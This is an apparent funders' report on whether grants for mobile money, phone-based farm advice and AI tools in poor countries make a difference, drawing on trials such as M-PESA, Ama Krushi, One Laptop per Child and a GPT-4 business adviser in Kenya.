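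Some of the research is weaker than it first looked. A trial in Uganda found that women's businesses made 15% more profit when a lender paid loans into mobile-money accounts instead of giving out cash. But *A Comment on "Resisting Social Pressure in the Household Using Mobile Money"* (Fiala, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that most participants were not assigned by the random procedure the study described.

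### What the grant changed

Hughes's account suggests the grant was decisive. Vodafone could easily have afforded another £910,000, but its selection rules would have favoured other projects, and outside money let Hughes bypass them. *Changing the Financial Landscape of Africa* (2012) supports this, arguing that people outside the phone industry deliberately championed products such as M-PESA. The grant also paid for part of a pilot whose original idea failed. Without the pilot's 500 borrowers, the team might not have learned so early that people mainly wanted to send money home.

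One could also argue that the grant hardly mattered, since a large company with a good product, a trusted brand and hundreds of dealers might have found the money eventually. DFID wrote that it had joined Vodafone to test an operation the company "had been developing", which suggests the work was already under way. But Hughes, who wrote much closer to the time, says the team settled on a product only after winning the grant. He is more likely to be right about the order of events, although he may overstate how much he needed the fund because it helped him build his project.

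Phone companies in the Philippines came up with mobile money without this fund, which supported projects only in Africa and South Asia. SMART Money and GCash both started before M-PESA, and GCash had 18,000 agents by about 2012, nearly as many as M-PESA at the time. A Kenyan firm could have copied them, but early services were slow to make a profit. *'Leapfrogging'* (Aron 2017) dates the first service for people without bank accounts to 2001 and reports that by 2011 only M-PESA had made an operating profit. Investors looking at the Philippines in 2003 would have had no proof that the idea was profitable.

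The grant most likely brought mobile money to Kenya sooner, perhaps by several years, but nobody can measure the delay it avoided. By the end of 2015 there were 271 services in 93 countries. Most started after M-PESA had shown that the idea could work, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened without the grant.

Even a small chance of a modest speed-up would have justified the money. Suppose the grant had only a 10% chance of bringing M-PESA forward, and by only one year. Starting a year earlier eventually adds a year of use at full scale. About 19 million Kenyans used the service to send money in 2013, so the expected gain is 1.9 million user-years. If the entire £15 million fund is counted as M-PESA's cost, as if the fund's other 27 projects had achieved nothing, each user-year cost about £8, or $13 at the 2003 exchange rate. A user who would otherwise have taken the bus saved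 that much in three average transfers.

The grant helped an unfamiliar idea get past an internal committee at Vodafone, and the firm then kept much of the reward. Safaricom barred its agents from serving rivals until 2014, and it earned $415 million in revenue from M-PESA in 2016. The usual argument for subsidising the first firm in a market, that rivals would have copied the product and left Vodafone with the costs, therefore fits this case less well.

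Grants and aid programmes have had much less effect where local conditions were poor. During a food crisis in Niger, an aid programme gave women phones and paid their benefits through mobile money. Their families ate a more varied diet than families who received cash, but the women made little use of the service for anything else. Later research there found that half of households would pay to send money by phone, but there were too few agents, and the programme had not built a network of them.

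M-PESA did badly in South Africa, even though Vodacom was offering a product that others had already paid to develop. In Nigeria, only 6% of adults had an account in 2017, and mobile-money agents were scarcer than bank branches. A reader commenting on Kaufman's post blamed a phone market split between many companies, but was relying on hearsay. Researchers who compared successful and unsuccessful launches across countries put more weight on relations with the regulator, the quality of the agent network and the strength of the phone company's brand.

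### Conditions to check before funding an AI product

One success cannot prove which conditions were essential, but the failures elsewhere suggest that money alone was not enough. The table lists checks that a funder can make on a firm's AI product, based on the conditions in Kenya. Market share may matter less for AI, since a chatbot can help a user whose relatives don't use it.

| What helped in Kenya | What to check for an AI product |
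|---|---|
| Vodafone could afford the project but ranked it below others. | Ask to see the decision that turned the project down, and the name of a senior executive who will defend it. |
| People already paid to send cash by bus or courier. | Find out what the intended users spend now on the job the tool would do. |
| A small fee covered the cost, such as 60 shillings to send 7,000. | Compare the yearly running costs per user with a price that users have paid in a trial. |
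| Safaricom already had dealers, customers and a trusted brand. | Count how many of the intended users the firm already reaches. |
| The central bank confirmed that it had no objection. | Get a similar letter from the relevant regulator before paying for expansion. |
| The team dropped loan repayments when customers wanted something else. | Let the firm change the product, and require it to record how people use it. |
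| The companies approved a national launch after one pilot. | Agree in advance which results would lead the firm to continue with its own money. |

A phone company that wants to sell a bookkeeping assistant to shopkeepers could plausibly pass all seven checks. A voice service for farmers who have never paid for advice would probably fail the second and third, even if it were useful. A grant to start it would need a plan for someone other than the farmers to keep paying for it.

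## What farm advice by phone shows about services users will not buy

For decades, governments in poor countries have sent agricultural extension agents to villages. Their advice is free to farmers, but few receive it. Phones can deliver similar advice for a few cents. Researchers have tested phone advice often enough to give a fair idea of what it achieves and who will pay for it.

### Why advice in person reaches so few farmers

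Many countries have more than 1,000 farmers for each extension worker. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) reports that extension workers often have little money for transport, favour people they already know and neglect women. In India, only 6% of farmers said they had received advice from an extension worker in the past year, and 70% distrusted what extension workers recommended.

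Agents are also hard to supervise, because a manager in town cannot see whether they visited a farm or what they said there. Cole and Fernando (2020) explain in *‘Mobile’ising Agricultural Advice* that agents with a monthly quota tend to visit the farmers who are easiest to reach and rarely do more than the quota requires. One session a year cost about $8.50 per farmer in the Indian state of Gujarat, and an agent who comes once a year is unlikely to be there when pests appear.

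A text message costs a cent or less and can arrive in the week when a farmer needs to weed. Farmers who cannot read can use a voice service such as Avaaj Otalo in Gujarat, which phones them each week with a recorded message about weather and crops. They can also call a free line, record a question and later hear an agronomist's answer. An agent in the field can easily show a farmer what a diseased leaf looks like, but a text or voice message cannot.

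### Small changes in what farmers buy

The best evidence on text messages comes from six trials with 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda, which Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change*. A public research agency ran one programme, two nonprofits jointly ran two, and One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells farm supplies on credit, ran three. All six recommended lime, a cheap powder that makes soil less acidic, and four also recommended particular fertilisers. The researchers randomly chose which farmers got the texts, then counted purchases using discount coupons and One Acre Fund's sales records.

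The texts raised the odds of following the advice by 22%. If 10 farmers in 100 would buy lime anyway, the odds are 10 buyers to 90 non-buyers, and raising them by 22% brings the number of buyers to about 12. The paper also reports an average effect of two percentage points, which is about the same small change.

Some of the trials compared different messages. Sending a text twice worked slightly better than sending it once, but further repeats added nothing measurable. Adding details about local soil taught farmers more about lime but did not lead more of them to buy it. Changes of wording, such as stressing losses instead of gains, made little difference. A call from a field officer also made little difference, and only 13% of the farmers who could request a call did so.

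The effect largely faded by the next season unless farmers received texts again. Farmers who already knew about lime responded about as much as those who did not. The texts seem to have worked partly as reminders, so a funder should budget for sending them every season. It should also ask for evidence before paying extra for more detailed advice, since farmers may learn from the detail and still not act on it.

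Self-reported results need particular care. In two of the Kenyan trials, the texts appeared to increase lime use more in surveys than in coupon records. Some farmers may have bought lime elsewhere, but others said they had bought it from shops that had none in stock at the time.

### Effects on harvests

The six trials did not measure harvests, and results differ among studies that did. The most encouraging result comes from western Kenya, where the Mumias Sugar Company buys cane from tens of thousands of small farmers. *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (Casaburi, Kremer and colleagues, 2013) tested text messages reminding farmers to weed or prepare for a fertiliser delivery. The researchers randomised 354 fields containing 2,327 plots and took yields from company records.

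Plots in the fields chosen for the service yielded 8% more cane than plots in the other fields. About two thirds of the farmers there signed up, and the researchers estimated an 11.5% gain for those who did. Most of the benefit went to farmers who had no recent training and little contact with company staff.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 8,081 plots, but had phone numbers for only 3,768 of them. Casaburi and Kremer's *Management Information Systems and Firm Performance* reports that the texts had no significant effect on yields this time. J-PAL's *Contract Farming, Technology Adoption and Agricultural Productivity* suggests that the season or the farmers may have differed, the company's financial and management troubles may have interfered, or the study may have missed a real effect.

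The two trials also recruited farmers differently. In the first, company staff signed farmers up at meetings in the fields, and the meetings may have prompted some of them to work harder. In the repeat, staff used phone numbers they had already collected. A funder should give the repeat at least as much weight as the first trial, because it was larger.

The second trial also tested a hotline for complaints about the company. The hotline reduced the share of plots that received no fertiliser from 7.4% to 4%, again without a measurable effect on yields. It helped by letting farmers tell managers about problems that field staff had missed.

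In Gujarat, Cole and Fernando gave about 800 cotton-growing households access to Avaaj Otalo, a phone advice service, and compared them with 400 others over two years. Half of the 800 also had a yearly in-person session. Nearly 90% of the 800 called the line, and they spent more on seed and irrigation, but their yields and profits did not rise consistently. The trial could reliably detect only large effects, such as an 11.5% rise in cotton yields. An earlier draft, *‘Mobile’izing Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2016), reported a 28% gain in cumin yields and a return of $10 for each dollar spent. A funder relying on the draft would have expected far more than the published paper supports.

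The largest of these harvest studies took place in Odisha, an eastern Indian state where about 4,900 extension staff serve more than eight million farmers. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) studied Ama Krushi, a free voice service modelled on Avaaj Otalo. They recruited 13,675 rice farmers and invited a random half to join. Surveys of the first 5,204 found that invited farmers had 1.74% higher rice yields and 4.12% higher total harvests than those not invited.

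Farmers with access to Ama Krushi were also less likely to lose their crop. The gain in harvest reached about 9% in areas with excessive rain, but the service made almost no difference after sudden river floods. Satellite estimates supported the survey results in the first year but showed no effect in the second. The researchers attribute part of the disagreement to changes in the area farmers planted, which the original plot maps did not capture.

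Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach pooled such studies in a review and estimated that digital advice raised yields by a modest 4% on average. Four of the eight results came from the two Kenyan sugar trials and two seasons in Gujarat. The other four came from services that also involved people, such as extension workers with an app. The review also reports the 22% increase in the odds of adoption, which comes from an earlier analysis of the same six text-message trials and so should not count as separate evidence.

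A later review, *Drivers and impacts of mobile phone-mediated scaling of agricultural technologies* (2025), estimated gains of 2% in yields and 5% in profits. Its yield estimate pools only four quite different studies. The sample size it lists for the Kenyan sugar research matches the first trial alone, so the review apparently leaves out the unsuccessful repeat.

The same review estimates that phones increase adoption by 2% on their own and by 17% when combined with visits or demonstrations. It labels these figures odds ratios of 0.02 and 0.17, which would mean that advice sharply reduced adoption, so the label must be wrong. The 17% is also an average of studies with very different results. It conflicts with the Kenyan trial, in which phone calls added nothing to texts, and with the 2019 review, which found no larger yield gains from services with a human component. The evidence therefore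 doesn't settle whether phones work much better alongside agents.

Many of these researchers have ties to Precision Development, the nonprofit that developed Ama Krushi. Shawn Cole co-founded it, Michael Kremer sits on its board, and two of the Odisha study's four authors work there. The researchers disclose these ties and have published several disappointing results. The average effect on yields is probably between zero and 4%. A funder should want an independent team to run the next large trial.

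### Why a tiny gain can be worth paying for

A text is so cheap that it can pay for itself even if very few people act on it. Fabregas and colleagues found that farmers whose texts recommended lime bought 1.18 kg more than the comparison group, on average. This average includes the large majority who bought none. Using field trials of lime, the researchers estimated that every 10 kg would add $2.10 to a farmer's profit, so 1.18 kg would add about 25 cents. The same method gives a much smaller gain for fertiliser:

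| | Lime, three texts | Fertiliser, four texts |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra profit per farmer | $0.25 | $0.07 |
| Cost at 1 cent a text | $0.03 | $0.04 |
| Benefit per dollar at 1 cent a text | about $8 | $1.75 |
| Benefit per dollar at 0.1 cent a text | about $83 | about $18 |

By the same estimates, texts cost about $1.50 for each extra farmer who tried lime. Field days, where farmers visited test plots, cost $38 to $46 per extra farmer, even though the researchers attributed only a fifth of the events' cost to lime.

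The ratios leave out the cost of writing, testing and managing the messages. If this came to $220,000 a season (an invented figure), the service would break even at one million farmers, because each farmer who receives the lime texts gains 22 cents after the cost of sending them. With 100,000 farmers, the gains would cover only a tenth of the $220,000. Ten organisations each running a small service could therefore all spend more than farmers gain, even if one large service giving the same advice would be worth its cost.

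The sugar trials show that even a very small effect can be worthwhile. The texts cost about 30 cents a plot, and each extra tonne of cane earned the company about $25. An extra 12 kg would have covered the cost, on plots that typically yielded around 20 tonnes. No affordable trial could detect a change that small, so the texts may have been worth sending even in the second trial. But someone could use the same argument to justify almost any cheap message, however useless, and farmers who get too many messages may start to ignore all of them. A funder should at least ask for evidence that people change what they do, which is easier to measure than yields.

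### Phones and fish prices in Kerala

If cheap information is worth so much, we might expect firms to supply it. The best-known example of information spreading without a donor comes from Kerala, in southern India. Before mobile phones arrived in 1997, fishermen could not learn prices while at sea, and they sold almost all their catch at their local beach. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen 2007) describes a January morning when 11 fishermen at one beach dumped their sardines for lack of buyers, while 27 buyers at beaches within 15 km were about to leave without any fish.

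Phone coverage reached different parts of the coast at different times, which let Jensen compare markets before and after it arrived. Fishermen with phones began calling several buyers before they chose where to land. A standard measure of how much prices varied between beaches fell from 60–70% of the average price to 15% or less. Waste, which had averaged 5–8% of the catch, disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by 8%, and consumers paid 4% less.

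Jensen, quoted in the World Bank's *Calling out poverty with mobile phones*, points out that phone companies ran the network for profit and that fishermen bought phones because they earned more with them. A donor who paid for the phones would have added little.

For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, Srinivasan and Burrell (2015) returned to the area and interviewed 80 people in the fish trade. They accept that phones made the markets work better but argue that the coast was unusual, because boats could land at several beaches and fishermen's credit arrangements left them free to choose between buyers. A fisherman who must sell to his lender gains little from hearing about a better price elsewhere. Government and fishermen's societies had helped create the freedom to choose buyers years earlier by investing in equipment and organising auctions.

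Price information is also easier to sell or share usefully than farm advice. A fisherman finds out the same morning whether a buyer told him the truth, and he can profit immediately by going to another beach. Even so, price information has not helped everywhere. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach cite benefits from sending grain prices to farmers in Ghana and Peru, but they also cite trials in India and Colombia that found no change in the average prices farmers received.

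### What farmers would pay for advice

Reuters Market Light sold Indian farmers texts with crop prices, weather forecasts and advice. In a trial published in 2012, Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten found that the service had no effect on how farmers grew their crops, how much they lost or what they sold, according to the summary by Cole and colleagues. The Indian service and iCow, which sold subscriptions in Kenya, have reached only a small fraction of their potential customers. When a service has no measured effect, low sales may simply reflect what it is worth to farmers.

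Cole and Fernando measured demand for Avaaj Otalo by offering nine-month subscriptions at randomly chosen prices. About 85% of farmers in the study bought one at 67 cents, but only 6.7% did at $4. Farmers would pay roughly $2 on average, while the service cost about $7 per farmer to run for nine months. Farmers who had already used it free for two years would pay about a quarter more than those who had not. As with bed nets in Kenya, free use increased later demand, but not by enough to cover the cost of the service.

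A firm might price out most farmers even if sending them advice cost it almost nothing. Cole and Fernando calculate that such a firm would earn the most by charging about $3.12, a price that only a quarter of farmers would pay.

Farmers can also get advice second-hand. A farmer who pays to learn which pesticide works can tell the neighbours, who then have less reason to subscribe. In western Kenya, no individual farmer would pay the full cost of a local soil test, but the farmers in an area were together willing to pay more than it cost. They offered less when they could ask someone else for the results. In Gujarat, friends of Avaaj Otalo users lost less cotton to pests, but the service could not charge them for that benefit.

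Farm advice is also unusually hard to judge. Good rain can make bad advice look sound, and drought can ruin the crop of a farmer who did everything right. After two years with 1,200 households, Cole and Fernando could not tell whether Avaaj Otalo raised yields, so a farmer with one field has little chance of finding out. This makes it harder for an honest firm to prove that its advice is worth more than a rival's.

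A firm can give advice for free and make its money selling fertiliser or pesticide, but then it gains by recommending too much of a product or the wrong brand. It also has little reason to tell farmers when to weed, or to promote a product with a thin profit margin. Some sellers build a reputation for honest advice, and Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach give the US company Farmers Business Network as an example. Building such a reputation is harder where farmers cannot check the advice and regulators are weak. In Gujarat, farmers with access to Avaaj Otalo relied less on pesticide advice from dealers, many of whom earned commissions.

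### Who else might pay

A large crop buyer has a better reason to pay for honest advice. Cane is expensive to transport and loses sugar after cutting, so farmers near the Mumias mill had few other buyers. The mill also had spare capacity. In the first trial, Casaburi and colleagues estimated that the texts raised company profits by $43 a plot and farmers' earnings by $54. The company would also have received more cane if farmers passed the advice on to their neighbours. A funder should ask such a buyer to cover the running costs, though a grant could pay for a trial whose results others can use. Dairies may have similar reasons to pay, but a family that grows maize to eat has no such buyer.

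Governments can pay for advice on food crops, as Odisha's has done. Precision Development built the phone service Ama Krushi with the state government, and donor money helped develop and test it. The state took it over in 2023, and it now reaches more than six million farmers.

Government services need testing as well as money. Several Indian states gave farmers soil reports, but only 8% of the farmers could understand them. With a simpler design and explanations by phone, at least 40% could. On one African helpline, giving callers some advice before the registration questions raised the share who reached the farming content from 52% to 63%. Officials may also promote crops that suit the government's export targets better than what farmers can afford.

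Farmers might still be able to pay for a very large service themselves. Precision Development estimated that its service cost about $2 a farmer each year when it had almost 600,000 users in Odisha. Farmers in Gujarat were willing to pay about that much for nine months. But a firm would also have to find customers and collect many tiny payments, and any price high enough to cover its costs would shut out some farmers who would benefit. Before committing to pay for everyone, a funder could test whether farmers would pay enough by offering subscriptions at several prices in districts that a large free service has not reached.

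## Checking that missing information is the obstacle

AI tools mostly supply information, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or advice, and information helps only if someone can act on it. Kenyan farmers who got texts with details about their soil learned more about lime but were no more likely to buy it. So a tool can be additional, in that nobody else would supply it, and still do little good. Funders also have to check what could keep the tool's output from leading to the result they want.

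### Finding the binding constraint

An obstacle is a binding constraint if removing it would improve the outcome, while removing other obstacles first would change little. Economists developed the idea to help governments choose between reforms. *Diagnosing human capital as a binding constraint to growth* defines the "most binding constraint" as the problem whose removal would add most to a country's growth. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Dani Rodrik urges economists to identify each country's most important constraint before recommending a remedy.

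Valerie Mercer-Blackman warns in *Constraints to growth* that this method seldom yields clear priorities, because analysts can show that almost any problem is a major constraint in some context. A funder can partly avoid this by choosing one outcome and quantifying each step that leads to it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 pregnant women in a district develop a dangerous complication. Midwives recognise half of the cases. Of the women they refer, 40% reach a hospital in time, and half of those find a surgeon and blood there, so ten women get treatment. The table compares an AI ultrasound tool that helps midwives recognise more cases with an ambulance service that gets more women to hospital.

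| What the funder pays for | Cases recognised | Reach hospital in time | Hospital can treat | Women treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| AI ultrasound | 90% | 40% | 50% | 18 |
| Ambulances | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20 |
| Both | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36 |

The tool alone adds 8 women and the ambulances alone add 10, but together they add 26, because the ambulances also carry the extra women whom the tool identifies. If the hospital had enough staff and blood for only ten of these operations, every row would end at ten, and the hospital would need more of both before the tool or the ambulances could help.

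A farmer who learns which fertiliser to use still needs cash or credit before planting, a shop that stocks it and a buyer for the extra crop. A tax office needs officials who are willing and able to pursue the people a tool identifies. J-PAL's *AI for social good* describes an Indian tool that flagged tax fraud more accurately than existing methods but did not increase the tax collected, partly because the office's procedures made it hard to act on the results. In Chile, AI-assisted performance reports made procurement officers more efficient only when their managers could also see the reports.

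A funder can often check whether missing information is the obstacle before anyone builds a tool, by looking at people who already have the information. If a specialist correctly diagnosed 50 patients last year and only five got the drugs, a tool that produces more diagnoses will probably help few people. A funder can also look for people trying to get around a shortage of expertise, such as nurses who phone a distant doctor at their own expense.

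Earlier trials of the same service without AI can also help identify the obstacle. If human tutors raised test scores, pupils evidently lacked something that tutoring supplies, and the funder only has to find out whether software supplies it too. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting through the Noise* counts more than 450 AI applications for health or education in low- and middle-income countries, and suggests that the safest investments use AI to make proven programmes cheaper or easier to expand.

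Applicants often know what is missing. Morgan Fairless, who writes about development, cites a survey of community health worker programmes run by charities. About 60% of the programmes used an AI tool, but two thirds of the charities said the systems they worked in were not ready for AI. Only one of 28 programmes reported meaningful integration with the public health system.

### The case that the obstacles lie elsewhere

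Deena Mousa thinks AI will do much less for poor countries than mobile phones did, even though her job is to find good grants in this field. She leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on the overlap between AI, global health and economic growth, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's profile *Deena Mousa*.

Her argument starts with the things AI needs around it, which economists call complements. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. About 13% of the region's people have no mobile broadband coverage, and another 60% are covered but don't use it. For the poorest fifth, the cheapest internet-enabled device costs about 99% of a month's income. Local data are also scarce. Developers of a skin-disease app reported about 70% accuracy on mostly light-skinned patients, but when researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggested diagnoses included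 the right one only 17% of the time.

Organisations also have to be able to use advice. Mousa points to an experiment that gave Indian textile firms free, hands-on consulting. Their productivity rose by 17%, but only slowly, and most had never adopted the same practices on their own, though anyone could read about them. She doubts that demand for AI will bring the missing complements with it, since electricity has been useful for 140 years and still hasn't reached those 600 million people. An investor gains little from supplying one complement when several are missing.

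Poor countries also have fewer office jobs for AI to speed up. In low-income countries, about 57% of workers farm and a third work in services, compared with 3% and 74% in high-income countries. As a result, fewer people will lose their jobs to AI, but Mousa argues that countries that avoid this disruption will also miss the economic boom.

Her point about other obstacles matters most for individual grants. About 90% of women with breast cancer in the United States survive for five years, compared with 40% in South Africa. She argues that software that finds tumours earlier would do little to close this gap where chemotherapy drugs are unaffordable and radiotherapy machines are rare. Similarly, better seeds and advice raised many small farmers' yields but did not reliably raise their incomes, because the farmers lacked credit or a market.

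Finally, Mousa expects the better off to take most of the gains. Singapore uses Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, while India uses it 0.27 times as much and Nigeria 0.2 times. The largest profits will go to the owners of the most advanced models, nearly all of them in the United States and China.

She considers mobile money a poor precedent because it suited the phones people had, removed an obstacle that really was holding them back, and left the gains with its users. Outside Kenya, it struggled where agents were scarce, which supports her view. But Safaricom recruited its own agents, so a determined supplier can sometimes provide the missing complement itself.

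Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining three theories of why countries stay poor. The first is that geography holds them back, including through tropical diseases, heat and poor soils. AI looks most promising here, because it could speed up the search for drugs and hardier crops and improve diagnosis and weather forecasts. Neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the global disease burden but less than 1% of research spending.

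The second theory is that countries stay poor because of their institutions. AI may help a competent government collect taxes or check contracts, but it cannot make powerful people pay what they owe, and it can strengthen a repressive government. The third theory is that countries grow rich by moving workers from farms into factories that export. Automation in rich countries could make cheap labour less attractive, and AI also threatens call centres and basic coding, which some economists had hoped would replace factories as a route to growth.

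Rethink Priorities concludes that AI is best at relieving constraints that may not determine long-run growth. For AI to drive lasting growth, geography would have to be the main obstacle, institutions would have to escape serious damage, and factory jobs would have to survive or be replaced by something as good. The researchers doubt all three. They still favour some AI grants for health and farming, usually combined with money for the staff and infrastructure needed to use the tools, and they want funders to invest in tools for government only where there is political will.

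This conclusion matters more for how a foundation divides its budget than for whether it should fund a particular tool. If export factories matter most, a foundation might pay for work on trade policy, but it would need reason to think its money could change that policy. A modest improvement in diagnosis may be much easier to buy.

### The optimists' reply

Optimists argue that AI adds most where experts are scarcest. It saves some time for a city hospital's 20 radiologists, but it gives a district without a radiologist readings it would not otherwise have. The World Bank notes that the global shortage of radiologists is worst in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Mousa accepts that AI readings in such places matter for people's welfare, but says they may do little for a country's prosperity and help patients only if treatment follows.

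Many donors would be satisfied with better welfare, even without faster economic growth. A child who survives because a nurse recognised pneumonia benefits enormously either way. M-PESA helped families through bad times, although the evidence that it raised productivity is much weaker. A funder that wants to save lives should therefore look for the constraint on survival, which may differ from the constraint on growth.

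The optimists also dispute how much AI depends on complements such as internet access, since the World Bank's "small AI" tools can run offline. The bank surveyed small firms in six developing economies and found that one in five already used chatbots, only modestly below the share in the United States. However, they mostly used them for simple tasks such as looking things up and writing.

The World Bank's job figures are also more hopeful than Mousa's. The bank expects AI to raise productivity meaningfully in nearly as large a share of jobs in developing economies as in rich ones, and it estimates that 4.5% of jobs in developing economies are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The two sets of figures partly cover different places, since Mousa's farming figures come from low-income countries, while most people in the bank's "developing economies" live in middle-income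 ones. The bank also expects AI to have a much smaller effect on productivity in developing economies than in rich ones if AI use stays at its present level.

The boldest claim, from the foreword to the bank's report, is that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The claim is about access to medical, legal, educational and farming services for billions of people who lack them, and the foreword gives no calculation to support it. The bank also says it depends on governments quickly supplying much the same complements that Mousa says are missing.

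Services can expand without improving outcomes. The bank reports that AI imaging in Bangladesh increased the number of patients screened daily for diabetic eye disease by 40%. To learn how much sight this saved, a funder would need to know how many of the extra patients had the disease and got treatment. The optimists are probably right about places where expertise is scarce and the later steps in care work, but nobody knows how many such places there are. Two well-studied programmes show how easily a funder can misjudge this.

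### One Laptop per Child in Peru

One Laptop per Child began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2005 to give poor children cheap, sturdy laptops. Peru was its largest customer. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that governments paid about $200 per laptop, so Peru's 902,000 laptops cost roughly $180 million. Each came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books, but no internet access.

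The government chose schools that had electricity and gave solar panels to others that needed them. It also planned a week of training for teachers. An early randomised trial still found no effect on test scores or enrolment after 15 months.

Schools may need years to learn how to use computers, so Cueto and colleagues followed a separate group of 531 rural primary schools for ten years. The government had chosen 296 of them at random to receive laptops from 2009. The programme soon gave those schools almost one laptop per pupil. The other schools later got some laptops, but never came close to one per pupil.

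The extra laptops did not improve test scores. The researchers ruled out gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) in maths and 0.03 in reading. A gain of 0.05 would move an average pupil past about two classmates in a hundred. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was about one percentage point lower in the laptop schools. The 2024 draft also suggested that fewer pupils finished primary school on time. The final version, *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025), reports no significant effect on whether pupils completed primary or secondary school or entered university.

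A survey of 140 of the schools helps to explain the failure. Lessons had barely changed, even though the schools had laptops and power. Teachers in the laptop schools were more likely to have had training, but they were no better at using computers than other teachers and used computers only a little more in class. Pupils became much better at using the laptops but did no better on tests of reasoning. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), a summary by the researchers, adds that only about a fifth of pupils took their laptops home.

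This is strong evidence against giving schools devices or AI subscriptions and leaving teachers to work out the rest. It is weaker evidence against AI tutors, which can explain a mistake and set the next exercise. Cueto and colleagues cite other trials in which learning software raised scores, especially when pupils used it in extra sessions after school. Rori in Ghana, one of the tutors that the World Bank credits with about a year of extra learning, teaches maths by text message on basic phones for as little as $5 a pupil. Someone still has to make time for the sessions, and pupils have to do the work themselves. The Center for Global Development describes a Turkish trial in which students who had used generative AI without safeguards did worse once they lost access to it.

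### A ChatGPT business adviser in Kenya

In 2023 Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether small businesses in Kenya would do better with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, the technology behind ChatGPT (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). The AI adviser answered questions over WhatsApp, giving three to five suggestions each time. The researchers had instructed it to suit its advice to Kenyan firms, for instance by suggesting a savings group instead of venture capital.

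Otis and colleagues recruited 640 business owners through Facebook and randomly gave 322 of them the adviser. The other 318 got a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used. Only 21% of the owners were in Nairobi, according to the paper's appendix, although the Center for Global Development calls this a Nairobi trial. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year, so these were far from the poorest people in Kenya.

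The researchers surveyed sales and profits four times over about two months. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses started in the weaker half did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than similar owners without it. Those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The loss was statistically significant, but the gain just missed the usual threshold for significance.

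Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar suggestions, about two dozen per owner, but they acted on different ones. Weaker owners tended to follow generic advice to cut prices or advertise. In the 2024 version, 39% of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners more often found something that suited their own business. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to keep working through power cuts.

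Otis and colleagues conclude that the weaker owners lacked the judgement to choose between good and bad suggestions. That fits the evidence, but they inferred it from comparing texts after the trial and did not test it experimentally. Weaker owners may also have lacked the cash for anything more ambitious than a discount. Two months may be too short for advertising to pay off, and owners reported their own profits. Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4 did, but they would still have only the information an owner chose to give them.

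The researchers also give conflicting figures for the owners' earlier use of AI. The appendix shows that 36% already used ChatGPT at least once a week, but their later article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, reports that 80% had never used any such tool. If the appendix is right, some of the comparison group were probably getting similar advice for free, so the trial may have understated the adviser's effects.

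Elsewhere, AI has helped weaker workers most. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites a customer-support assistant, trained on the best agents' conversations, that mainly made novices more productive. The paper argues that AI narrows gaps between users when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or does a task reliably, but can widen them when users must decide which of its output to accept. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) found that people less skilled with AI gained little from it, or even did worse, when teaching themselves a technical subject. Giving participants maps of the main concepts made their results less unequal.

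An AI business adviser might therefore do less harm if it asked for an owner's costs before suggesting a discount, or passed large decisions to a human. A funder would have to test these changes, and should also ask for separate results for the weakest users, because the Kenyan average did not show the losses among the people a donor would most want to help.

### Questions to put to an applicant

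- Which step fails most often now? The applicant should be able to trace 50 or 100 recent cases from the first contact to the final outcome and show where people dropped out.
- What happens to people who already get the right answer? If most correctly diagnosed patients go untreated, the applicant needs a plan for treatment as well as a tool.
- What will users have to buy, borrow or travel to before they can follow the advice? The budget should show who pays for it.
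- Who has to act on the output, and could they lose by doing so? A health ministry that has already budgeted for the extra drugs shows more commitment than one that has signed a letter of support.
- Has the same help worked when people provided it? If it failed, the applicant should explain which cause of the failure AI would remove.
- Who chooses between the tool's suggestions? If users do, the pilot should measure what the weakest of them choose and whether they end up worse off.
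- What would you do with the same money if you could not spend it on AI? An applicant who would hire nurses or buy drugs may have named the binding constraint.

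## Comparing an AI grant with other uses of the money

An AI tool may remove the most important obstacle in a place no firm would have served and still be a poor use of a grant. If the tool costs $25,000 per life saved and bed nets cost about $4,000 per life saved, the funder should usually buy the nets. Most comparisons are harder because the funder has to weigh different kinds of benefit, such as a better harvest against a child's survival, and often has no good evidence of what the tool achieves.

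### What the money could buy elsewhere

GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and directs donations to them, compares different results on a single scale. GiveWell (2025) counts doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year as one unit of value. Preventing the death of a child aged one to four is worth 127 units, and preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability is worth 2.3. GiveWell drew these weights partly from a survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, and partly from about 70 of its largest donors. It says it is still unsatisfied with the method. A funder who puts more weight on income than GiveWell does will rate tools for farmers more highly.

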